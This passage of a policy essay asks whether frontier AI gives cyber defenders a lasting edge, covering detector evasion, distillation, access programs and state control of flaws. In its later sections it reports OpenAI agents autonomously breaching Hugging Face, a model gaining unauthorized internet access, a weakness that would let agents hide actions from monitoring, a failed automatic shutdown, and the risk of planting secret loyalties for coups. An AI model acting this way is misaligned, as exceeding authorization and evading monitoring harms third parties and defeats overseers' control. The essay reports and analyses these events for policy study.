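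Disguised text is harder to detect. "Humanizers" are tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors, and public leaderboards now rank them every month. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested five detectors on 92 passages from US government documents, AI rewrites of those passages, and humanized versions of the rewrites. The best detector was Jev, a general model that chooses between options, with an AUROC of 0.86 on the humanized text. The other four scored between 0.65 and 0.69. When each detector was set to flag 5% of the human originals, Jev caught 57% of the humanized texts and the others caught 5% to 20%.

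Two older statistical detectors did worse than chance on rewrites by 2026 models, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. They tended to rate the human originals as more AI-like than the rewrites. The rewriting instructions asked for a stereotypical AI style, so the rewrites are not a typical sample of AI text, but the result still shows that a detector can stop working when the text changes.

Using a humanizer to evade detection can also alter a document's details. Wang and colleagues checked 11 commercial humanizers in October 2026, and all of them changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that had any. This matters more to someone writing a technical report than to someone sending out spam.

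False alarms may limit detection more than missed AI text does. At its default setting, Jev called 24% of the human originals AI-written. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) shows that changes to human text can also cause false alarms. In detectors set to a 1% false alarm rate, paraphrasing raised the rate to as much as 20%, and inserting invisible characters raised one detector's rate to 98%. An attacker could use such changes to get innocent people flagged until nobody trusted the detector.

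### What hardening and detection cost over time

Google describes patching, defenses that make exploits harder to write, and searching for flaws as recurring work. Preventing flaws in new code takes more effort at the start but leaves fewer to deal with later.

Suppose hardening costs 10 now and 1 a year to maintain, while equally effective detection costs 2 a year. The present value of a cost is the amount someone would need to set aside today to pay it. At a discount rate r, a cost c paid every year forever, starting a year from now, has a present value of c/r. At 5%, the present value is 10 + 1/0.05 = 30 for hardening and 2/0.05 = 40 for detection.

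Detection can cost more as attackers become more capable, because defenders may need larger models to recognize better disguises or more staff to check alarms. If the annual cost grows at a rate g below r, its present value is c/(r − g). The table shows this and other changes to the example.

| Change to the example | Hardening | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 |
| Detection costs grow 3% a year | 30 | 100 |
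| Detection costs fall 2% a year | 30 | 29 |
| Defenders repeat the hardening every 10 years | 46 | 40 |
| Defenders repeat it every 10 years and detection costs grow 1% a year | 46 | 50 |
| The discount rate is 10% | 20 | 20 |

If detection costs stay constant, hardening has to last about 14 years to be cheaper than detection. If they grew by 5% a year or more, their present value would have no limit.

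The cost of checking documents could also fall. At standard prices, Desai and colleagues could check 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for $27, compared with $376 for Pangram's detector. Cheaper AI might more than offset the extra work that better disguises create.

Hardening may also need less maintenance than in the example. Vander Stoep reports that Android's Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. If hardening needed no extra maintenance, its total cost would be only 10.

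The example leaves out the damage from attacks that get through. If detection allowed an extra 1 a year in losses, the present value of its total cost would rise from 40 to 60. For a rare catastrophe, these losses could matter much more than the cost of the protection.

### Detection that lasts and hardening that ages

Spam filters have worked for decades even though spammers keep changing their messages. An email provider can compare huge numbers of messages, which gives it the many samples that Chakraborty and colleagues say detection needs. Spammers also earn very little per message, so a filter doesn't have to stop every one to make spam unprofitable. If spammers use a new model to get ten times as much spam through for a week, users are annoyed until the provider updates the filter.

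This kind of managed contest is much riskier when one success can do great harm. AI could also weaken the provider's advantage by making every message different. Filters would then have to rely more on features that are harder to vary, such as the sender's identity and the site a link leads to.

Structural protections don't always last either. The US government adopted an encryption standard called DES in 1977. Its 56-bit keys had about 72 quadrillion possible values. In 1998, a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days by trying possible values. Large quantum computers could eventually break some of the encryption in use today. But defenders can often leave a wide safety margin, since each extra bit in a key like those used in DES doubles the work of guessing it.

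Hardware protections can fail more suddenly. In 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let ordinary programs read memory the hardware was supposed to keep private. Software that relied on this protection immediately became less safe, even if its own code was correct. Organizations that depend on structural protections still need a way to replace them.

### Which kind each reading relies on

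If the lag is a one-time window, defenders have to rely on structural hardening, because the protections they build must keep working as attackers' models improve. Hardening on the scale of Android's takes far longer than the lag, so it has to start early.

For the lag to be a standing advantage, defenders must renew their detection with each new model. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a lead can help a lot with this. But detection has to keep pace with attackers' disguises, and attacks have to remain distinguishable from normal activity.

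Most defenders will use both structural protections and detection. In Lohn's example of ten weak layers, each fails 43% of the time. If all ten rely on detection and a new attacking model raises each failure rate to 50%, an attack becomes about 4.5 times as likely to get through. If five are structural and still fail 43% of the time, it becomes only about 2.1 times as likely. Hardening part of a system therefore reduces the added risk when defenders are late in updating the rest.

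## What could end the frontier lead?

Defenders must renew some protections with each new model, and those protections work only while defenders get better models first. Defenders could lose that lead if frontier models stopped improving, if followers caught up, or if the leading companies slowed down. Even a lasting lead could fail to protect people if a frontier system acted against them.

### When better models stop being more useful

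A performance ceiling is a level beyond which extra computing power adds little or nothing. Pilz and colleagues show how such a ceiling lets followers catch up. Once the leader reaches it, further efficiency improvements barely raise the leader's performance (the performance effect) but keep lowering costs for followers (the access effect). Followers who were six months behind reach the ceiling six months later, which ends the lead.

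Progress may also slow gradually. If the leader's error rate on some task halves every year, a follower six months behind makes about 1.4 times as many errors.

| Leader's error rate | Follower's error rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 8 |
| 5% | 7% | 2 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.4 |

The lag is six months in every row, but in the last row most users wouldn't notice the difference between frontier and widely available models. A defender facing 10,000 attacks might, because a filter that misses 1.4% of them lets 140 through, compared with 100 for one that misses 1%.

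Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings from practical ones. At a technical ceiling, a model has already learned everything its training data can teach it about the task. They cite a study that found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment and suggested that most uses of AI are far from reaching one. At a practical ceiling, the model keeps improving, but the improvement is no longer useful. For example, software that responds to a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from recognizing rarer words.

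A test can also have its own ceiling, well below either of these. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the top score on AISI's "The Last Ones" network but could not break into the harder Zero Energy network, which GPT-6 Astra did. A follower that matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the easier network would have looked level with the frontier while lacking a very important skill.

The limits that matter most for security are the points beyond which a better model no longer improves attack or defense, and they can favor either side. If a program has no exploitable flaws left, a better model won't help anyone attack it. Some harms, such as an attack on an unpatched server, require only a certain level of capability, so an attacker whose model reaches that level doesn't need a better one.

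Pilz and colleagues conclude that near a ceiling, safety depends mostly on whether the field favors attack or defense. In the earlier contest formula, when defense had a tenfold advantage, a six-month lead held the attacker's chance of success to 3%, and losing the lead would raise it to only 9%. When attack had that advantage, the attacker's chance was already 78% with the lead and would rise to 91% without it.

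### How followers learn from the leader's model

Followers can also catch up while the frontier is still advancing. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on another's output, such as its answers, reasoning or judgments about which answer is better. Developers often do this with their own models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* discusses unauthorized distillation and warns that the second model can learn a capability without the first one's safeguards.

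In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The largest campaign Anthropic described at that time, by MiniMax, involved over 13 million exchanges, and when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours (Just Security). When a new Claude model came out, the MiniMax campaign moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*.

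The campaigns continued. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models and said the attack ran from April 22 to June 5 (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). On September 8, three US security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese developers' strategy (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). These three make the open-weight models that testers have used to measure the lag.

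OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to extract its models' step-by-step reasoning, which the company hides from users. The activity began in early July. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, and it says it had fully stopped the campaign by July 28. It linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI.

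Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for that link. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful." Moonshot had already denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation, and the campaign probably came too late to contribute much to that model. The campaign is better evidence of how hard followers are trying than of how much they gained.

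Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months distillation saves. Under the simple model of spending and efficiency, a developer that spends a tenth of what the leader spends should trail by about 22 months. Distillation would have to make that spending five times as effective to cut the lag to 6.5 months, which is close to the measured lag. Published research or higher spending would have the same effect, so the short lag doesn't prove that distillation is the cause.

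To test how much hidden reasoning helps in training one model on another's work, OpenAI trained copies of a student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive security. Some copies were given the teacher's exact reasoning, while others were given only the answers, summaries and tool use that an ordinary user sees. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the copies given the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, they stayed ahead only when they could use the most computing power tested, and did worse than the others with less.

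This suggests that hiding the reasoning removes only part of what a follower can learn. OpenAI says that, in its own test, it cut the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test doesn't cover learning from ordinary answers. OpenAI was also acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, so demand for its models' output remained high.

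Distillation can shorten the lag but is unlikely to end it. A follower needs access to the leader's model, then time to collect its outputs, train on them and release the result. When a company limits a new model to selected defenders, it also keeps most of those outputs from followers.

### Theft and publication

Someone who steals a model's parameters may get the model before its developer releases it. That attacker's lag would be zero or negative, since most defenders wouldn't have the model yet, though the attacker would still need enough hardware to run it. No theft of a leading company's parameters appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, but a single success could undo years of investment in staying ahead. If the thief kept the model private, tests of open-weight models would show no change in the lag.

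A leading developer could also publish its own best model, which would end the lag for that model's capabilities at once. Pilz and colleagues cite Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 as an example of a major developer publishing an advanced model.

Publication by developers behind the frontier has mattered more in 2026. If they stopped publishing their best models, the lag would grow even if their research kept pace.

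### Do pauses at the frontier shorten the lag?

A pause shortens the lag only if followers keep advancing and no other leader does. OpenAI's autumn pause was too short to have much effect. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models got limited access to the internet without permission on September 20, and that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, after 11 days. Even if every other leader had stopped too, 11 days would have been only 5% to 9% of a lag of four to seven months.

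In late September, OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorized. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months later (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

Other companies kept advancing the frontier despite OpenAI's caution, which may have lost OpenAI first place for a while. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had already passed GPT-6 Astra on a general index of AI capability, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed it on some coding tests. When GPT-6.2 launched in November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 57.

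Delaying a release can leave defenders less time to prepare. Suppose a company has a new capability in January, and followers working independently will match it in July. If the company gives defenders the model in January, they have six months to prepare. If it waits until March, they have four. But if followers need the model's outputs and take six months to learn from them, a March release means they catch up in September, and defenders still have six months. Holding back a release therefore hurts defenders most when followers can advance without copying. The company can avoid the problem by giving defenders access during the delay.

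Safeguards can also hinder defenders. OpenAI says the stricter cyber safeguards in GPT-6.2 may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Defenders with special access may not notice these limits, but others could find an open-weight model more useful for some work.

The pause also produced some defensive work. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, but hadn't yet released a new version, which they have now done.

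A six-month pause by every leading company could erase the whole lag if followers kept going. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that pacing development would make sense, but no pause announced in 2026 was nearly that long. Followers that rely on distillation would also slow down once they had nothing new from the leaders to copy.

### When the attack comes from the frontier

The argument for a standing advantage assumes that the best models work for defenders. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke through the company's own research infrastructure and into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents acted autonomously and combined several weaknesses, some previously unknown, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

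The lag between frontier and open-weight models didn't protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it already ran on frontier models. The victim of such an attack may even have a weaker model than the attackers, if the agents run on one that its developer hasn't released. In the contest formula, with strength doubling every four months and m = 1, an attacker whose model is three months newer than the defender's succeeds 63% of the time.

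The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. Many of these actions may have been much less serious than the break-in. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

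A developer can detect a problem quickly and still fail to contain it. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown staff expected did not happen, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Exame. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks and considers them sufficient for now, though it accepts that future models may find other gaps.

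A longer lead makes defenders safer from criminals with open-weight models, but it also makes it harder for anyone outside the leading companies to stop a frontier system that escapes control.

### What keeps the leaders ahead

Leaders' growing investment can offset much of what followers gain by copying. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and that the largest investors could double their spending on training every two years. Under the simple model, if a leader did that while its followers' budgets stayed the same, the lag would grow by about three months every year. But followers are also spending more, and Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to sustain exponential growth only for a limited time.

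Leading AI developers also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, which probably gives their researchers cheaper computing power than outsiders can buy.

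AI-assisted research could strengthen the lead. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. A leader that used such a model privately would have better research tools than its followers.

But developers behind the frontier will get similar tools later. The US think tank CNAS (2026) notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped with its own training. CNAS worries that Chinese developers keep the gains from each American model they distill, just as AI starts to speed up research.

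If everyone's progress speeds up in the same way at each level of capability, followers repeat the leader's path a fixed number of months later, but each month of lag means a larger gap in strength. With strength doubling every four months, a six-month lead holds an attacker to a 26% chance of success (again with m = 1). With doubling every two months, the same lead would cut this to 11%. So AI-assisted research could make a standing advantage stronger even if the lag in months never grew. It would also make any delay in deployment more harmful.

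### More computing power with equal models

Pilz and colleagues see an advantage in running more copies of a model. If both sides have equally good models, this advantage should be largest in tasks where repeated attempts find things that a single attempt misses, such as searching for software flaws.

Suppose an attacker and a defender use the same model, every search is independent, and the defender fixes every flaw they find. The table shows the chance that an attacker who searches a program ten times finds a particular flaw that the defender has missed.

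| Chance of finding the flaw in one search | Defender searches 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 9% | 3.5% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Running ten times as many searches almost eliminates the easiest flaw but hardly affects the hardest. If a program had 1,000 flaws of the hardest kind, the attacker would still have about nine after the defender ran 100 searches. More computing power also produces more reports, and the maintainers who review them and fix the flaws were already the bottleneck in 2026.

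Cheap open-weight models weaken the advantage because attackers can buy more attempts with the same money. In the comparison of three projects described earlier, searches with GLM-5.3 cost about a fourteenth as much as those with Mythos. But defenders can run the same cheap models, and frontier prices are also falling. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched the old GPT-6 Astra's index score at $1.01 per task, compared with $6.24 for Astra (Mynavi News). A defender with a larger budget than the attacker can still buy more searches, whatever the price.

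Fraud and disinformation take so little computing power that defenders may gain little by outspending attackers. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) used records of more than 5,000 open models to show that the model size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. It also estimated the computing power needed for campaigns modeled on real cases, including disinformation, personalized phishing, cloned voices and faked images. Ten V100s, older chips that together cost thousands of dollars on eBay, would meet even the upper estimate for every campaign.

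Puri simulated the computing work but did not run the campaigns, and he accepts that models this small may not yet be good enough for all of them. He also warns that high test scores don't always mean a model is useful. Still, a bank has to screen calls for cloned voices or require another check before it moves the money, because it can't stop a cloned voice from reaching a customer just by running more AI than the caller.

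Defenders' advantage also depends on how they divide their computing power. Suppose they have 1,000 times as much as one criminal group but must protect 10,000 organizations with different systems. If they divide it equally, each organization gets a tenth of what the group can use against a single target. If all 10,000 run the same program, defenders can use all their computing power to search it for flaws, and the same fixes protect every organization that installs them.

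## Does a standing advantage entrench companies and states?

A standing advantage could entrench both companies and states, because someone has to keep supplying the newest models to defenders while withholding them from attackers. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government made most of the decisions about who got access. They gave it to many defenders but turned some away without a full explanation. In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for every customer. Lasting control over markets or citizens is so far mostly a prediction.

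### Who counts as a defender?

A model that can help defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them. A security tester may ask for a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a thief may ask for it in the same words. The AI company therefore has to judge the person as well as the request.

That judgment largely determines what a user can do. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only the most trusted users can use, completed 95% of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% for users with a lower level of approval and 1.5% for everyone else.

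Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. It started with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports. Anthropic picked organizations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This protects many people through a small number of members, but it leaves out local hospitals and small software companies.

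OpenAI began with a more open principle when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and let individuals and organizations apply. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the program's stated aim as giving access to legitimate defenders of all sizes, using objective criteria that include identity checks. The program now operates under the Daybreak name. Individuals have to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organizations go through a business check by an outside company and then a suitability review by OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

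Anthropic moved closer to this model in October, when it opened a larger Cyber Verification Program to applicants. The table combines the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) with those OpenAI offers through Daybreak.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
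| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Much the same as Defense Access | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security tests and research into flaws | Organizations |

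Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members, which Anthropic had invited in the spring, moved into that tier without a new review for current models, so they kept an advantage over later applicants.

Some criteria are objective. For example, a security testing company can support its application for Red Team Access with a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. Other criteria leave room for judgment, such as the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," which OpenAI considers but an outsider would find hard to check.

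OpenAI and Anthropic both leave out some legitimate defenders. Independent researchers can't apply for the stronger tiers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, although attackers can target people anywhere. In an October version of its rules, Anthropic said it also considers whether someone could divert the technology or force an organization to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

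DigitalToday reports that OpenAI runs a separate access program for governments, which South Korea and Japan joined after the United States and Canada. OpenAI also supplies NATO's communications agency and national cyber agencies in Europe, according to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

Neither company's published rules include an appeal to anyone independent. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and it can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has admitted that an error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals' access, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

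Any admission check will let in some attackers and reject some defenders. Suppose 100,000 people apply, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. A check that stops 95% of attackers but rejects 5% of defenders lets in five attackers and turns away 4,995 defenders. A stricter check that stops 99% of attackers but rejects 20% of defenders lets in one attacker and turns away 19,980 defenders. Keeping out four more attackers means rejecting almost 15,000 more defenders. That may be worthwhile if one attacker could cause a disaster, but a rejected attacker can also wait a few months for an open-weight model of similar strength.

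### The US export-control directive

On June 12, 2026, the US government overrode Anthropic's choice of defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

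The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outside experts also objected to how the government acted. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) criticizes an arbitrary process in which the standards are unknown, the legal authority is contested, and good relations with officials might matter as much as safety.

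Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the government also held back OpenAI's latest model and lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that the company then restored Mythos 5, with the government's approval, to a set of US organizations.

The shutdown frustrated customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Defenders could still use Anthropic's other models. Going 18 days without the new models would be about a tenth of a six-month lag. A longer shutdown could be much more serious, because the government can't switch off open-weight models that attackers have already downloaded.

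Officials have also influenced who gets access in less visible ways. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic wanted to expand Glasswing and the government stopped it. Officials reportedly gave a shortage of computing power as one important reason.

### How companies could become hard to replace

A company that stays ahead could entrench itself by offering defenders a better model than they can get elsewhere. Defenders would build their security work around the model, and the company could improve its products by learning from their use which attacks they face and which defenses work. Switching would become expensive because defenders would have to retrain staff, rebuild tools and pass another company's checks. Their payments would help fund the next model, which would renew the company's lead.

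Some of this is already happening. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month of OpenAI's models in its defensive work. IBM, Accenture, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike are among the partners that can build OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to put Mythos into tools that hospitals, utilities and financial companies use. A small organization may therefore depend on an AI company it has no contract with.

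The companies also collect user data. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default and says it needs this for safety monitoring. There is no public evidence that it uses the data to gain a commercial advantage.

Admission rules give the companies some power over possible competitors too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets approved users sell access or build a restricted model into a product without further permission. This restriction has a good safety reason, since a reseller's customers could avoid the identity checks. But Anthropic also sells a code scanner, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, and a company with a rival scanner needs Anthropic's approval to use the same model. Investors seem to have expected AI companies to take business from security companies, whose shares fell by 5% to 11% after news of Mythos emerged, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

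Falling prices suggest that entrenchment had not gone far by late 2026. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2, a newer and better model, costs $8 and $40, a cut of 68%. Lower running costs may explain some of the cut, but a company without serious competitors would have had less reason to pass on the savings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models of similar general ability, so many customers could switch between them.

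Open-weight models limit what any company can charge for an older capability, because after about six months a defender can often get a comparable model and run it without permission. Suppliers therefore have the most power over customers who always need the newest model, and defenders must always have it to keep a standing advantage.

### How states could keep flaws for themselves

A government agency that discovers a software flaw can tell the developers, who can repair it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. A state with early access to the best models may find valuable flaws before anyone else. The more of them it keeps secret, the more it gains from staying ahead, while everyone who uses the software remains exposed.

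The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to disclose. The White House published its charter in November 2017, which sets out these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends either disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to respond.
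3. Agencies that disagree have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. The Equities Review Board, whose members include Homeland Security, Commerce, the Pentagon and the CIA, decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. It weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations.
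5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the developer within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The process has large exceptions. An agreement with a foreign government or private company, or a sensitive operation, can prevent disclosure. Most decisions are secret. According to a report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that agencies had submitted in earlier years. The report omits the number of flaws the government kept secret.

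Keeping a software flaw secret can go badly wrong. The NSA reportedly used one in Windows for more than five years before hackers stole the exploit, known as EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers, including some in British hospitals.

AI could find flaws faster than several agencies can discuss each one. Anthropic reported over 5,000 flaws to open-source maintainers between spring and November 2026, about 130 times as many as the US government disclosed in fiscal 2023. An agency running a similar search could find far more than the board has time to consider.

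AI also changes the case for keeping software flaws secret. By RAND's 2017 figures, an agency that kept 100 flaws would have expected about six to become public within a year. If widespread AI searching raised that number to about 50, the agency would have much less reason to keep them. But different models still miss many of each other's findings. The agency would be most tempted to keep the flaws that only the newest models can find, since these would stay useful until other people had models that could find them too.

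Government access to new models is growing. Leicht says an executive order in June gave the NSA the job of defining which models concern national security and created a voluntary process for officials to examine capabilities before anyone else. He expects officials who see a model first to realize they could also delay its release.

Since 2021, China has required companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. This could be another way for its agencies to learn of flaws early, possibly before a patch exists.

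There is no public evidence that any government has kept secret a flaw it found through an early-access program. The known cases led to fixes. The European Union's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have published fixes for all four. Poland's response team helped find six flaws in widely used network equipment, which the manufacturer has fixed. But the public record is limited evidence, because governments have strong reasons to publicize the flaws they helped fix and hide any they kept.

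### How defense could extend surveillance

A security team has to watch a network to notice intruders, so it records who logs in, which files they open and where data goes. As attackers get better at imitating normal users, the team may need more detailed records or the contents of messages. Police, intelligence agencies or employers may then want those records for other purposes. If each new model that attackers use gives defenders a reason to collect more, monitoring that was meant to be temporary can become permanent.

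In 2026, AI companies extended monitoring mainly to the people who used their restricted models. Anthropic may ask individual applicants for a live selfie as well as photo ID, and organizations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they do background checks. Users in its program must normally accept human review of activity that automated systems flag. These people chose to apply for tools that could do serious harm, so monitoring them is very different from monitoring the general public.

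The concern about wider surveillance rests on experience with earlier security measures. In response to the September 11 attacks, the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans, most of whom were not suspected of anything. Most of the public learned of the program only in 2013, and it had lasted more than a decade when Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

Leicht worries that a government could use advanced AI to monitor AI development itself, by tracking chips and watching developers who were catching up, and so widen its own lead. He thinks this could make control over AI more stable than control over earlier technologies. A state might be able to use AI to stop others from building their own, which was not possible with the printing press. This is a prediction about future systems, and no state has managed it yet, as the continuing spread of open-weight models shows.

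Better design can reduce the monitoring that defense needs. Anthropic is developing a system that would check for misuse while the records stay in storage the customer controls, though it was not yet generally available at the start of December. Structural hardening can reduce monitoring further, since a login key works without anyone reading the user's messages and memory-safe code doesn't require a record of who uses the program.

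### What a coup would need beyond a defensive lead

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much more extreme outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed help from soldiers, officials and others, who could refuse. If AI systems could do enough of these people's work, a small group might be able to seize power without them.

Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers:

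- Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law or the institution.
- Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system during training, so that it appeared normal until it had an important role.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking.

Exclusive access is the closest link between a standing advantage and a coup, but a defensive lead is not enough for a coup. A group attempting one would need AI that could replace most of the people it would otherwise have to persuade, not just AI that finds software flaws. It would need control over military systems, or the ability to build its own. It would have to get past the checks inside its own company or government, and act before others with similar AI could respond.

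Those conditions did not hold in late 2026. Several companies had comparable public models, and hundreds of organizations could use versions with fewer restrictions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not working for a secret group, and nobody used the attack to take power.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, check it for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Early-access programs can help with this sharing if they include organizations able to stand up to the company and the government. Programs that include only close allies of both could increase the danger of a coup.

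### Can defenders share the advantage more widely?

Clear admission rules would make it harder for companies to favor their friends or punish their critics. A company could publish its criteria, give reasons for each refusal and let an independent body hear appeals. It would have to keep some details of its checks secret so that attackers couldn't learn to pass them, but an independent reviewer could still see those details. Anthropic has suggested that an outside organization with members from business and government might eventually be the best home for work like Glasswing.

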